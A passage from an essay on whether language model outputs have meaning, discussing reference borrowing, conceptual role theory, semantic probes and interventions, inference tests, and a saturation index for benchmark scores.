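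Another reply accepts that meaning involves reference but denies that speakers need direct contact with what they refer to. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen argue that she can refer to Peano because she got his name from a community that uses it for him. A language model also gets its words from that community.

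Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both replies. They argue that borrowing a name's reference requires intending to use the name as others do, and they deny that language models have such intentions. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. They also argue that a conceptual role is not enough for meaning. An electronic circuit can follow the same pattern as the word "and", giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, but this does not make its output a statement that two things are true.

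### What a semantic probe could contribute

How well a probe recovers tags or dependencies has almost no bearing on Bender and Koller's own argument. They describe semantic dependency graphs as a kind of "deep syntax" and allow that a system could perhaps learn them from form alone. Wu and colleagues presented their experiment partly as a response to doubts about learning meaning without grounding, but their finding that DM graphs were harder to extract than syntax trees neither strengthens nor weakens those doubts.

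A probe also cannot show what a model's words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, with the same sentences and statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so every probe would give the same result on both. But the thought experiment assumes that people would write the same sentences even if the words had different meanings. If "coconut" meant "nail" in English*, its speakers would have to keep writing that nails grow on palm trees. People's reasons for writing what they do connect real text to the world, and Piantadosi and Hill rely on this kind of clue.

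Probes are more useful for checking what philosophers assume about the models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has "just one vector encoding of the name" Muhammad, although millions of people share it. That is true only at layer 0. From layer 1 upwards the vector can vary with the context, and a probe could test whether it distinguishes a famous boxer from a bank customer with the same name. A good score would refute this step of their argument, but it wouldn't show that the model has the intentions they require.

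Probing bears most directly on the dispute under conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill hold that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or objective. But a probe that assigns EPS to "bought" tests only one very general relation, which "bought" shares with "sold", "ate" and "went". The roles that distinguish buying from selling involve ownership and payment. To test them, an experimenter could replace the model's internal representation of "bought" with that of "sold" in a sentence about a car, then ask who has the car, who received the money and what colour the car is. If the model represents the roles and uses them, the answers about the owner and the money should change together, while the answer about the colour stays the same.

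### Inference and question answering

With inference and question-answering tests, researchers can ask about ownership directly. These tests can cover every case in the table of omissions, work on models whose vectors are not available, and allow comparison with people. A plain question also avoids some annotation conventions, such as the requirement for exact phrase boundaries, which lost gpt-oss-120b marks on semantic roles.

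A model can answer correctly for the wrong reason. Bender and Koller cite a test of argument comprehension on which BERT did remarkably well until researchers added negated versions of the items, when its performance fell to chance. BERT had learned which words tended to accompany the right answer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains why this matters more on some views of understanding than on others. If understanding is simply reliable behaviour, better tests are enough, but if it depends on internal states or on reference, even good tests are imperfect evidence.

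Today's models have made the problem more pressing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, and many tests associated with sophisticated thinking in humans. Yet small changes to a question can still cause them to answer incorrectly. In one classic test, someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away, and the question is where he will look for it. A model may have read the story and its answer many times, so it could answer correctly from memory. Making the cupboard doors transparent changes the correct answer, which helps to show whether the model is reasoning.

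High scores also leave less to compare. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses an index of saturation, the point at which the best models reach a ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably:

$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{\Delta}{\text{SE}_\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the leading models' scores and $\text{SE}_\Delta$ is its standard error. A gap of two standard errors gives an index of 0.02 (low saturation), while a gap of 0.3 standard errors gives 0.91 (very high saturation). Two models with nearly equal scores on a saturated inference test may still reach their answers differently, and a probe can look for such differences.

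The two kinds of test can also disagree because they measure different abilities. Denning's group stress that in the human brain, the system that processes language is distinct from those for logic and common sense. Someone may understand who sold a car to whom and still draw the wrong conclusion about who owes tax on it. A wrong answer to an inference question is therefore weak evidence that a model has confused the roles, and a probe on the same sentence can help locate the error. Diego-Simón and colleagues, for example, compared Llama 3's confidence in its answers with their probe's errors.

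*Agentic Large Language Models* considers a claim about a model's cognition well supported when the model's behaviour persists when the test changes, its vectors encode the relevant facts, and interventions show that it uses those facts. Few studies have all three kinds of evidence, and most interventions have been done on small models and narrow tasks.
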